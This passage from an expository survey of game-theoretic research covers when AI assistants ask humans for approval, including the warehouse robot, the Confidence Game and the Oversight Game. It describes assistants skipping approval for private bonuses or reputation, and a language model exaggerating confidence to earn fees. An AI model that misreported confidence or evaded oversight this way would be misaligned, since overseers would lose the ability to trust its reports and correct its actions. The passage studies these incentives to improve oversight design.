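where v is still the action's value to her. The assistant defers if the average harm that her vetoes would prevent is greater than its bonus. So if it handled many kinds of code, and her vetoes prevented average losses of 2, 5, 10 or 20, an assistant with a bonus of 6 would ask only about those with losses of 10 or 20. Requests would become rarer as the bonus grew, and each would concern a more dangerous action. The absence of a request would become less reassuring.

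How the assistant earns the bonus also affects when it stops asking. An assistant that earns it for any completed run still gets half of it, on average, when it asks about modern code. If it earned the bonus only by acting alone, perhaps because its maker advertises how rarely it interrupts people, it would stop asking once the bonus reached 2.5 instead of 5.

Now let the assistant attach a label, "legacy" or "modern", to its requests. When their interests were identical, labels raised the payoff to 2 because they also let her stop legacy code on version 2.0, where running it costs her 1. An assistant with a bonus above 1 would rather have that code run, so it goes on running legacy code without asking. The labels help her more if she can require the assistant to ask every time:

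| Bonus | May act alone, no labels | May act alone, labels | Must ask, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Above 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When the assistant must ask, she can believe the labels no matter how large the bonus is. With each label, she approves the code on one version, and the versions are equally likely, so a false label wouldn't make the code more likely to run. It would only make the code run on the wrong version, which the assistant still cares somewhat about avoiding.

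This depends on the two labels being equally persuasive. If 70% of computers had version 2.0, "modern" would win approval more often than "legacy", and an assistant with a bonus above 4 would call all code modern. She would then learn nothing from the labels and would earn 1.4, compared with 2.2 if the labels were honest and 1.1 if all code ran without her approval. So her veto is worth keeping even when she can't trust the assistant's explanation.

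### Asking for help and looking able

An assistant may have no stake in a particular action and still care how capable its requests for approval make it look. A company might give more freedom to an assistant that seems competent, and training might reward an assistant for seeming competent.

*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) models human decision-makers who care about both making the right decision and their reputation, and who can consult an adviser for free. Levy found that some of them choose to decide alone because it makes them look capable. They also contradict other people's recommendations too often, for much the same reason. Advisers who care only about the outcome expect this and slant their recommendations to compensate, which makes the advice less accurate.

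A small example, with numbers that are not Levy's, shows how large the effect on reputation can be. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be able or weak. Able assistants find 20% of cases hard, and weak ones find 60% hard. If both ask about hard cases and handle the rest alone, the human should revise her belief that the assistant is able as follows:

- after a request: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%
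- after it acts alone: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

So an assistant facing a hard case can raise her opinion of it by 42 percentage points if it acts alone. It is not lying to her, and she is interpreting its behavior correctly. If she gives more autonomy to assistants that seem able, they have a reason to ask for approval too rarely.

How far the assistant falls short of asking as often as it should depends on what is at stake. Suppose asking about a hard case is worth 2, and the assistant places a value of R on the overseer being certain of its ability. It always asks about hard cases if R is below 4.8, asks about 62.5% of them if R is 6, and never asks if R is above 8. The decline is gradual because acting alone becomes less impressive as more assistants do it in hard cases. When assistants ask about 62.5% of hard cases, acting alone raises the overseer's confidence in an assistant's ability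 only to 58%.

The overseer can weaken this incentive by checking what happens when the assistant acts alone. Suppose half of the hard cases it handles alone go visibly wrong, and easy ones never do. She then knows from a failure that the case was hard, and her belief drops to 25%, the same as after a request. The expected gain in reputation from acting alone falls by half, to 21 points, and an assistant will ask about every hard case if R is below 9.6.

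Asking can also make an assistant look good, because able assistants may ask more often if they are better at noticing danger. Suppose 40% of cases are dangerous whichever assistant handles them, and able assistants notice 90% of these while weak ones notice only 30%. If assistants ask whenever they notice danger, able ones ask in 36% of cases and weak ones in 12%, so a request raises the human's belief that the assistant is able from 50% to 75%. An assistant that wants to look able would then ask too often. Before rewarding or penalizing requests, an overseer needs to know which kind of assistant makes more of them.

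Some concern for reputation can also make requests more useful. *Reputation and Information Aggregation* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2016) adds advisers who want to look competent themselves and so name whichever answer seems more likely. If a leader always asks for advice, her request carries no information, and when one answer is the clear favorite beforehand, the advisers all name it whatever they have privately observed. A leader with a moderate concern for her reputation asks only when her own evidence contradicts the favorite. The advisers can then infer from her request that the matter is in doubt, so they report what they have observed.

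Suppose, for example, that the odds are 4 to 1 that plan A is right, and an adviser's private evidence is correct 75% of the time. If that evidence points to plan B, the adviser still thinks A is more likely, by 4 to 3, and recommends A. But if the leader asks only when her own evidence, which is correct 70% of the time, points to B, the same adviser thinks B is more likely, by 7 to 4, and recommends B. The adviser's answer is informative in the second case because the leader asks selectively.

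Catonini and Stepanov also found that a very strong concern for reputation stops the leader from asking at all. They argue that much the same would hold if advisers cared about good decisions but had to spend effort to inform themselves, because advisers who expect unnecessary questions stop making the effort. An overseer who has to decide how carefully to read each request is in a similar position. This gives the assistant's designer a reason to discourage some requests, even when asking has no downside for the assistant.

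### A language model paid when people rely on it

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) combines a private interest with reputation and tests a language model. An AI agent privately learns whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent earns the fee whether it succeeds or fails. A low report is similar to a request for the human to take over, except that here the user always decides who does the task.

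The user doesn't know whether the agent is able or whether it is honest, in the sense of always reporting truthfully. She sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it. Arghal and colleagues solved the game for two rounds and proved that it has no equilibrium in which agents free to choose their reports all tell the truth. If the user expected every agent to tell the truth, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty.

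An agent can become less honest when the human overseeing it trusts it more. If she would still trust it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If it could lose her trust after one failure, and it cares enough about the next fee, it exaggerates its confidence only some of the time.

In the experiment, the researchers told the language model its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the importance of the next round. On average, the model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

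These averages imply that the model's low reports deserve much more weight than its high ones. If half of the tasks are hard, a high report raises the probability that a task is easy from 50% to only 64%, while a low report raises the probability that it is hard from 50% to 96%. Low reports were rare but almost always correct, as one would expect when the model had to pay a fee to make them.

The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts, but honesty does not appear to be the reason. In 95% of the cases where it expected the two reports to earn different amounts, it chose the one it expected to earn more. It also predicted that users would accept about 68% of its high reports in situations where they would have accepted all of them. A model that predicted users' responses more accurately might therefore exaggerate more.

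The researchers also gave the assistant real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which it had to judge its own chances. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% correctly. With a fee at stake, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

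Arghal and colleagues calculate that, because of the measured exaggeration, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. She could recover only 29% of that loss by learning how the agent reports and adjusting for it. She could not recover the other 71%, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need. The users in these calculations follow Bayes' rule exactly, so actual people might do worse.

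### Who sends the signal

Two other recent papers describe people's dealings with AI as a signaling game but assign the roles differently. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025), the human is the sender. The paper extends the risotto model described earlier to cases such as a shop employee deciding whether to refund a customer. As in that model, the assistant defers in response to the human's signal, and she learns nothing from it.

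In Hila's paper, the AI is the sender, its outputs are the signals, and the human decides how far to rely on them and what to verify. The confidence game assigns the roles in the same way. Hila stresses that the interests of companies and users can conflict, and gives the example of chatbots, which companies can design to foster emotional dependence. Hila also doubts that game theory can treat an AI as a player with human-like beliefs and desires. That objection affects predictions of how an assistant will respond to a bonus, but not the calculations above of what a request reveals, which depend only on how often the assistant asks in each situation.

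Whoever sends the message is the one whose honesty has to be explained. A human whose assistant serves only her has no reason to misstate her preferences, but Benavoli and colleagues note a possible exception when she knows in advance that she will choose wrongly if the assistant defers to her. A misleading message could then help her once, but probably not if they interact repeatedly.

The paper also describes an assistant that proposes whatever the human is most likely to approve, instead of what would benefit her most. It calls this strategy "corporate" because the many exchanges it leads to are profitable for a company that charges by use. If such an assistant knew a rational user's preferences exactly, it could propose anything slightly better than what she already had, since she would approve it. An assistant's private interest can therefore also lead it to ask too often. A request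 from this assistant would mean that she is likely to say yes, whether or not anything is wrong.

Once the assistant has a private bonus, we can no longer assume that the human is honest. Suppose the bonus is 6 and she tells the assistant that her computer runs version 1.0. It will run modern code anyway, because the bonus outweighs her loss of 5 from a crash. If she could convince it that her loss would be 10, it would not run the code, so she has a reason to exaggerate. An assistant that expected her to exaggerate would discount her complaints, and she would then have the same difficulty as Crawford and Sobel's expert in conveying how much harm a crash would do.

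## The warehouse robot: a warning the operator may not believe

A warning can fail even when the assistant and the human want exactly the same thing, because the human may not realize that a request for approval is a warning. In the File Deletion Game, for example, a human who ignored the signal approved everything when modern code was rare. Tong's model of this kind of failure shows how much a robot and its operator lose when the operator ignores the signal, and how she might come to heed it.

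### The grasp and its payoffs

A floor operator supervises a mobile robot that picks items off warehouse shelves. She is responsible for speed and safety but knows nothing about robotics. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reaching grasp. Its cameras and force sensors tell it whether the shelf bracket is sound or partly collapsed, which she can't see from the floor. She sees only how a grasp turns out:

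| Outcome | Value to her | Chance if the bracket is collapsing | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item falls | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick, shelf unstable later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

The average values are:

- dangerous grasp: 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) + 0.10 × 0 = −840
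- safe grasp: 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = +430

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and the operator knows what the outcomes are worth to her. These values are for an operator who minds accidents. Tong also allows for an operator who doesn't, perhaps because she cares only about speed. She would never want to stop the grasp. The robot considers the two kinds of operator equally likely. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the grasp is dangerous.

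The robot can act alone or ask the operator for approval. If it asks, she either lets the grasp go ahead or stops it. Tong adapts this arrangement from Overman and Bayati. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, stopping the grasp subtracts nothing, and a stopped grasp is worth 0. The robot and the operator receive the same payoff.

### Why the robot doesn't ask

If the operator minds accidents and learns nothing from being asked, she expects the grasp to be worth

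0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49

This is better than 0, so she would approve. A robot that has found a collapsing bracket would therefore lose 100 by asking and still cause the accident, so it does better to act without asking. Although the robot and the operator are each responding sensibly to the other, a grasp worth −840 on average goes ahead.

If they both know that the robot asks only when the grasp is dangerous, a request raises her probability of danger from 30% to 100%. The expected value falls from +49 to −840, and she stops the grasp. Averaged over safe and dangerous grasps, the change in payoff depends on the kind of operator:

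| | She minds accidents | She doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous grasps she stops | 30% | None |
| Harm avoided, per grasp | 0.30 × 840 = 252 | 0 |
| Cost of requests, per grasp | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 30 |
| Change in payoff | **+222** | **−30** |

Since the two kinds of operator are equally likely, the average gain is (222 − 30)/2 = 96.

Tong's software example has the same structure. A chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent that is about to rewrite a login system. The agent has found that the rewrite will expose a hidden bug and lock some users out when traffic is heavy. The executive knows how much she cares about reliability but cannot see the bug. If she ignores what the agent's request for approval implies, she will approve the rewrite.

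### Two thresholds and the harm between them

When the robot decides whether to ask, it already knows that the grasp is dangerous. What it doesn't know is whether the operator minds. If the chance that she does is b, and she treats a request as a warning, asking saves 840 with probability b and always costs 100. It is therefore worthwhile if

b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12

This condition doesn't depend on q, the operator's prior probability of danger. If dangerous grasps were ten times rarer, the robot would ask a tenth as often and the total gain would be smaller, but each request would be just as worthwhile.

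An operator who ignores the signal steps in only if the grasp looks bad on her prior alone, that is, if 840 × q is greater than 430 × (1 − q). This requires

q > 430/1,270 ≈ 0.34

Her prior of 0.30 is just below this limit. The two thresholds divide the possible situations into four:

| | Her prior of danger is at most 34% | Her prior is above 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she minds is below 12% | Robot acts alone | Robot acts alone |
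| Chance that she minds is above 12% | Robot asks only if she treats a request as a warning | Robot asks about dangerous grasps |

The lower left cell is Tong's region of avoidable harm. The robot knows the grasp is dangerous, and asking would be worthwhile if the operator understood the request. But she would approve the grasp anyway, so the robot doesn't ask. Tong calls the 34% threshold "the price of non-credible communication" because it disappears once the operator treats a request as evidence.

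Within this region, the average loss is q × (840 × b − 100). When b is one half, the loss grows from 96 at a prior of 30% to 106 at 33%, but it is zero at 35%. An operator who slightly overestimated the danger would avoid the whole loss. Her pessimism would do no harm, because she can stop a grasp only when the robot asks, and it asks only about dangerous ones. She could do equally well by following the rule "stop whenever the robot asks", without calculating any probabilities.

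If stepping in also has a cost, both thresholds rise. At a cost of 100, the robot needs a 13.5% chance that the operator minds, and an operator who ignores the signal steps in only if her prior is at least about 42%. So if stopping the robot is tedious, she would allow a dangerous grasp in more cases.

### Whether an unexpected request should convince her

Suppose the robot asks for approval for the first time, and the operator had thought there was no chance it would. She can't use Bayes' rule to work out what the request means. Game theorists have proposed rules for such surprises, including the *intuitive criterion*, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as giving no weight to senders who could never gain from the unexpected signal.

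A robot with a safe grasp could never gain by asking. If the operator approves, the grasp still goes ahead, but with an added penalty of 100. If she stops it, they incur the penalty and also lose the benefit of the grasp. A robot with a dangerous grasp would gain by asking if she treated the request as a warning and stopped the grasp. On this reasoning, which is not part of Tong's analysis, the first request should already convince her that the grasp is dangerous, even if nobody has told her what requests mean.

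This reasoning depends on asking having a drawback for the robot. Otherwise, a robot with a safe grasp would lose nothing by asking an operator who approves, so she could not rule out a safe grasp so firmly. She also has to believe that the robot asks for a reason. If a timer or a software fault might have triggered the request, she can infer much less from it.

The robot also has no reason to mislead the operator in what it says. Farrell and Rabin call a sender "self-signaling" if the sender wants the listener to believe it is a certain type only when it is that type. Here the robot wants the operator to believe that the grasp is dangerous exactly when it is. A request that said "The shelf may collapse" would therefore be believable, and the operator would not have to work out who could gain from asking.

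Timing may also matter, because the operator in Tong's game decides whether she would step in before she learns whether the robot has asked. A perfectly rational operator would consider what a request would mean. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) propose a theory in which people overlook what they could infer from a hypothetical event but draw the right conclusion once they observe it.

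One of their examples is a trade between two players. The second player knows that the trade is equally likely to lose him 1 or gain him 3. The first player knows which it will be, and accepts only when the second would lose. If they choose at the same time, the second player may treat the first's acceptance as a coin toss unrelated to whether the trade is good for him. He then expects a one-in-four chance of gaining 3 and a one-in-four chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 0.5, so he agrees to a trade that can only lose him money. If he sees the first player accept before he chooses, he understands why and declines.

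On this theory, an operator would ignore what a request implies if she set her approval rules at the start of the shift, but not if she decided after seeing the request. Deciding later would not help in two other cases Tong considers, where the operator doesn't know the robot's policy or the interface doesn't present requests as warnings.

### How many safe grasps the robot can ask about

So far, every request has concerned a dangerous grasp. Tong shows that the best robot never asks about safe ones, but a real robot might do so because its sensors are imperfect or its designers are cautious. The following calculation is not in the paper, though it uses the paper's payoffs. Suppose the robot asks about every dangerous grasp and also about a share s of the safe ones. An operator who minds accidents and interprets requests correctly should still step in if the harm she prevents outweighs the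 benefits she gives up:

840 × q > 430 × (1 − q) × s

If the operator's prior is that 30% of grasps are dangerous, she should heed the robot's request as long as s, the share of safe grasps it asks about, is below 252/301, or about 84%. She should therefore heed even a robot that asks about most of its safe grasps. But if only 5% of grasps are dangerous, s has to be below 42/408.5, or about 10%.

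Requests stop being worth their cost well before she should stop heeding them. With b at one half, each request about a dangerous grasp gains 320 on average. Each request about a safe grasp costs 100 and, half of the time, leads her to stop a grasp worth 430, for an average loss of 315. Beyond a certain share of safe grasps, the pair would do better if the robot never asked:

| Prior chance of danger | She should heed requests if the robot asks about fewer safe grasps than | Requests are worth their cost if it asks about fewer than |
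|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 44% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% |

Whatever the prior probability of danger, the operator will heed the robot's requests only if at least 34% of them concern real dangers, and the requests will raise the pair's joint earnings only if at least about half do. If the prior is 30% and the robot asks for approval on 60% of safe grasps, she will still step in when asked, and she will be right to. But the pair will earn 36 less per grasp than if the robot had never interrupted her.

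If the robot also misses some dangers, the limits in the middle column shrink in proportion. With sensors as good as the database checks in the opening example and the same 5% prior, a request would raise her probability of danger to only about 30%, too low for her to step in. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Even when an alarm detects most collisions and has a low false alarm rate, few of its warnings concern real collisions, because collisions are rare.

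The calculation also assumes that she gives the hundredth request as much attention as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that when reviewers tire, safety is highest if a coding agent doesn't refer every action to a human.

A cautious manufacturer could exploit the fact that the operator should sometimes heed warnings that don't benefit her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Exactly half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge convicts them all, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation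 and still has no reason to decide differently.

The operator needs only a 34% chance of danger to stop a grasp, because an accident is worse for her than a stopped grasp. A manufacturer who wanted to avoid accidents above all else could therefore have the robot ask about every dangerous grasp and just under 84% of safe ones. She would then stop almost 89% of all grasps, although only 30% are dangerous. The robot's requests would be credible in the sense that she would be right to act on them, but she would gain almost nothing from them before counting the interruptions, and would be worse off after counting them.

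### Learning from accidents

Tong then lets the operator and the robot work together over many rounds. The robot keeps proposing the same kind of grasp, which is either always dangerous or always safe. An operator who ignores requests can still learn from what happens after each grasp, without knowing anything about shelf brackets.

In the warehouse example, one dangerous grasp is always enough to make the operator willing to step in. Ninety percent of dangerous grasps end in a toppled stack or a fallen item, and either one proves that the grasp is dangerous. Even the mildest result, a normal pick with later instability, is twice as likely if the grasp is dangerous, so it raises her probability of danger from 30% to 46%, above her threshold of 34%. But if she minds accidents, her average loss from that one grasp is 840.

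Learning takes longer if dangerous and safe grasps can lead to the same outcomes. For these cases, Tong derives limits on the average number of dangerous grasps before she crosses the threshold:

L/η ≤ average number of grasps ≤ (L + M)/η

L is the distance from her initial belief to the threshold, measured in log-odds. η is the average distance one outcome moves her belief toward the threshold, and M is the largest distance one outcome can move it.

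Suppose that 20% of dangerous grasps and 10% of safe ones cause an accident. If an accident costs 11,000 and any other grasp earns 1,700, the average payoffs are still −840 and +430, so her threshold doesn't change. Each accident doubles the odds of danger, and each uneventful grasp lowers them by a ninth. If she starts at 5%, on average she will need between 51 and 67 grasps, including at least ten accidents, before she is willing to step in.

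She can learn this way only from grasps that go ahead. When she stops one, she never finds out how it would have ended, so she loses evidence about whether the robot's request was justified.

### Asking now in order to be believed later

The robot can also teach her by asking. Tong considers an operator who learns from a request one round late. She uses her earlier belief to decide on the current grasp, but by the next round she has worked out that the robot asks only when the grasp is dangerous.

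The first request then costs 100 and prevents nothing, because she approves. From the second round on, she stops the grasp each time the robot asks, provided she minds accidents. The robot has to keep asking, since each round brings a new proposal that it would otherwise carry out. It therefore pays 100 in every round and, with probability b, saves 840 in every round except the first. If γ is the weight that a payoff in the next round has compared with the same payoff now, asking in every round is better than never asking if

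γ × b × 840 > 100

Tong writes the original threshold of 0.12 as b*, so the new one is b*/γ. It is about 0.13 if γ is 0.9 and 0.24 if γ is 0.5. The robot must be surer that she minds when the future counts for less, because the benefit comes later than the first payment.

With b at one half and γ at 0.9, asking in every round gains a total of 2,780 compared with never asking. If the operator had understood the first request at once, the gain would have been 3,200. The difference of 420 is the expected harm from the first grasp.

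But never asking is a weak alternative, because she would also learn from accidents. Tong leaves open how the two ways of teaching her compare in general, but the examples here show that either can be better. In the warehouse, one dangerous grasp is enough to convince her. A robot that acts alone in the first round and starts asking in the second gains 2,880, 100 more than if it had asked from the start, because it avoids the loss from a request she would have disregarded.

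When accidents are weaker evidence of danger, asking immediately is better. In the example where 20% of dangerous grasps end in accidents, an operator who starts at 5% needs at least four accidents to cross her threshold. Even if the first four grasps all ended in accidents, waiting for her to learn from them would gain the robot only about 2,100. Requests are therefore most useful when the operator would be slow to learn of the danger from experience.

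Asking in every round is not the best possible policy either. If she approves the second request, already knowing that a request means danger, the robot can conclude that she doesn't mind accidents. It could then stop asking, but Tong's fixed policy has it keep asking and lose 100 in every later round.

### What the model leaves out

Tong's robot can only act alone or ask. It cannot drop the grasp, as the assistants in the off-switch game and the File Deletion Game could, and this makes the failure look worse. Suppose an operator who doesn't mind accidents values a dangerous grasp at 430. With both kinds of operator equally likely, the robot's options for a dangerous grasp are worth:

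| Robot's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | −205 |
| Asks an operator who ignores the signal | −305 |
| Drops the grasp | 0 |
| Asks an operator who treats the request as a warning | +115 |

If the robot expected her to ignore the signal, it would abandon the grasp, and no accident would happen. They would still lose something, because an operator who doesn't mind would have wanted the item. But the average benefit of a credible request, across safe and dangerous grasps, would be about 35 instead of 96.

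The simple thresholds also assume only two kinds of grasp and two kinds of operator, and that the grasp's safety is unrelated to which kind of operator is on duty. With more kinds of grasp, the robot may go ahead without asking even when a grasp is unsafe. If it also knew of a minor hazard worth −150 to an operator who minds, asking would avoid an average loss of 75 but carry a penalty of 100, so the robot would not ask. Tong's general method tries every combination of a set of situations in which the robot asks and a set of operators who step in. Two kinds of situation and two kinds of operator give 16 combinations, but ten of each give about a million.

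The result that a request from the best robot always means danger depends on common payoffs. If the robot's maker earned money from each completed grasp, the robot might ask too rarely, as the assistant with a private bonus did. It might also ask for the wrong reason, to protect its reputation. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, because a user who then does the task herself never sees it fail. They find that this can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

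Tong also does not work out the best policy over many rounds, in which the robot would weigh each request's immediate effect against what it teaches the operator. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) solves a related problem for a public agency that warns of recurring disasters such as pandemics. The public is unsure how accurate the agency's information is, so each warning affects how people will respond to the next one. Under the best policy, the agency reports everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. It plays down some threats when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high. Tong's operator never doubts the robot's sensors, so the model cannot show whether a robot that shared her payoff would ever have a reason to play down or exaggerate its warnings.

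## Two language models that learn when to ask and when to oversee

Tong calculates which rules the robot and the operator should follow. In practice, an assistant and its overseer would each have to learn their rules from experience while the other's behavior was still changing. Overman and Bayati designed the Oversight Game to study this. They published it in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

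The game adds a layer of control to an assistant whose original training is over. At each step, the assistant's old policy proposes an action, and nobody alters that policy. A second policy decides whether to act alone on the proposal or to ask. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the assistant or to oversee it:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts alone | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
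| Assistant asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the assistant down |

The human can correct an action only if the assistant asks while she is overseeing. The original off-switch game had a single decision, but here each decision affects the situation the players face next. Both players see that situation in full, though Tong later gave each of them private information.

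The human chooses whether to oversee without seeing whether the assistant has asked. Overman and Bayati explain that people cannot monitor every decision as it happens, so in practice they decide beforehand where to pay attention.

### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

A player's *value* is the total reward that player can expect, with later rewards counting for less. In a *potential game*, a single function Φ measures both players' incentives. If one player changes policy and the other does not, the value of the player who changed moves by exactly as much as Φ. Each value is therefore Φ plus an extra term that only the other player can affect:

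assistant's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the assistant's policy

Overman and Bayati add the *ask-burden assumption*, which is that the human's extra term does not fall when the assistant switches from asking to acting alone in some situation. Using this assumption, they prove in their first theorem that if such a switch does not lower the assistant's own value, it does not lower the human's either.

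The proof has two steps. First, the human's policy stays the same, so the assistant's extra term does too, and the assistant's gain equals the gain in Φ. Second, the human's value changes by that gain plus the change in her own extra term, which by assumption is not negative. For example, if the switch raises the assistant's value by 2 and raises the human's extra term by 1 by sparing her an interruption that only she minds, her value rises by 3. The result also holds for a series of switches, as long as each one helps the assistant and the human never changes her policy.

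A common payoff satisfies both conditions automatically, but the theorem then says only that two players with the same payoff gain together. Overman and Bayati also describe a case with different payoffs. The human's only correction is a shutdown worth 0 to both players, and she alone bears the burden c of a request. If the action is worth a to the assistant and h to her, switching to acting alone raises her extra term by

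q × (h − a) + c

where q is the probability that she oversees. They therefore assume that h is at least as large as a. But q belongs to her own policy, which cannot affect her extra term in a potential game. In a game with one step, the formula therefore fits a potential game only if h and a are equal. The players may differ over the burden of a request, but not over the value of the action.

The theorem therefore does not cover an assistant with a private bonus for running code. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant with a bonus of 6 gained 0.5 by running modern code without asking, and the human lost 2.5.

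Overman and Bayati prove two weaker guarantees for payoffs that differ:

- If the players' values never differ by more than δ, a switch that gains the assistant more than 2δ also benefits the human. With a bonus of 6, this covers only gains above 12.
- If each player's reward at every step stays within κ of a shared reward, a switch that helps the assistant lowers the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight on later rewards, as in the warehouse example.

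Even when the assistant and the human share a payoff, the theorem only compares two choices by the assistant while the human's behavior stays the same. It shows that the assistant's change won't leave them worse off, but their combined habits can still be bad. In the warehouse, a robot that stops asking an operator who ignores the signal raises both their payoffs by 100, as the theorem predicts, but the dangerous grasp still goes ahead.

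### Whether the assumption leaves out information

The ask-burden assumption excludes a human who benefits directly from being asked more often, such as a reviewer whose employer pays her for each request. It might also exclude one who learns from requests. In an experiment in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot asked people about their preferences, choosing questions that would reveal what it had already learned. People inferred this correctly from the questions alone. An overseer could use such knowledge to decide which other jobs to give the robot. Suppose a request burdens each player by 1 but teaches the human something worth 3 to her on another job. If the assistant stops asking, it gains 1 and she loses 2.

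The assumption is not the main reason that requests carry no information in this game. It also holds in Tong's model, where a request can be very informative. It holds there automatically because the players share a payoff, so the benefit of the information counts for both. The main reason is that the human in the Oversight Game already sees everything the assistant sees and chooses before she could learn of a request. A request she sees too late could still inform her later choices, as in Tong's model with repeated rounds, but Overman and Bayati's human chooses according to the current situation and keeps no record of earlier requests.

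The two players can therefore come to agree on when to ask only through training. Each has to learn which situations are dangerous, and overseeing is useful only where the assistant has learned to ask. The rewards in their first experiment show how this could go wrong. An unsafe action costs both players 50, asking costs 0.1 and overseeing costs 0.05. When the proposal is unsafe, the immediate payoffs are:

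| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts alone | −50.00 | −50.05 |
| Assistant asks | −50.10 | −0.15 |

If the assistant never asks here and the human never oversees, neither can gain by changing alone. This is an equilibrium, much like babbling, and it leads to an unsafe action every time. Overman and Bayati prove that the *best* pair of policies is safe if the penalty is large enough, and that it uses no more oversight than safety requires. But their learning method is guaranteed only to approach some equilibrium.

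Players who begin by experimenting should escape this trap easily. Asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and overseeing is worthwhile if the assistant asks more than 0.1% of the time.

### The grid experiments

In the first version of the paper, a simple program learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. Overman and Bayati then froze its policy and put a random quarter of the open cells off limits, including some on its route. A second program played the human and could correct the first only by picking a safe move at random. It represented an overseer who can recognize danger but does not know how to do the job.

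The shared reward penalized unsafe moves, requests, oversight and, slightly, every step. It contained nothing else about the task. After training, the pair avoided the forbidden cells and still reached the goal, though by a less efficient route.

In the later version, the hazards are lava. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The players learned to concentrate oversight near the lava without being told where to ask.

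The theory does not fully explain this success. It guarantees safety only if the penalty exceeds (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η), where η is the lowest probability of an unsafe move under any pair of policies that is not perfectly safe. With the first version's costs and a γ of 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 30%. Players who choose partly at random can easily have a much smaller chance of making an unsafe move.

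Overman and Bayati also tried a version in which the players' rewards differed. The assistant alone lost 0.05 for each request, and the human alone lost 0.5 for overseeing. The pair still learned to avoid all the lava. The assistant asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so at least a fifth of the requests received no oversight. The result is much better than the weaker guarantee requires, because with κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, that guarantee would still hold if the human lost as much as 200, the equivalent of four unsafe moves.

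### From grids to software tools

The main experiment used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 test scenarios for AI agents that operate software. In one, a user hosting a party wants the assistant to unlock a smart door for everyone she invited by email, starting at 8 p.m. She hasn't said which emails count as invitations or when the access should end.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a map of about ten steps, with two risky ones on average. At a risky step, the assistant avoids the danger if it asks and the overseer oversees. Otherwise, there is usually a 70% to 95% chance of a penalty between 18 and 50. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 from the score, and completing the task adds 30.

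In the party scenario, three simple strategies have these expected rewards:

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | −32 |
| Always ask and oversee | about −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | about +10.5 to +12.6 |

The paper reports +21 for the selective strategy, but the lower figures follow from its own penalties. Each consultation subtracts 6, and there is a 30% chance that the first one ends the task early with a reward of only 6. Selective oversight is best in either case, and Overman and Bayati chose the penalties so that it would be.

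They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30.5 billion parameters, one as the assistant and one as the human overseer. The copies had separate added weights and learned independently from the shared reward, on 114 of the scenarios. The other 30 served as a test. On average over ten runs, their behavior changed as follows:

| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
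| Assistant asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Assistant asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

(The paper's own average for the assistant's requests at risky steps is 99.2%, but its figures for the ten runs average 99.4%.)

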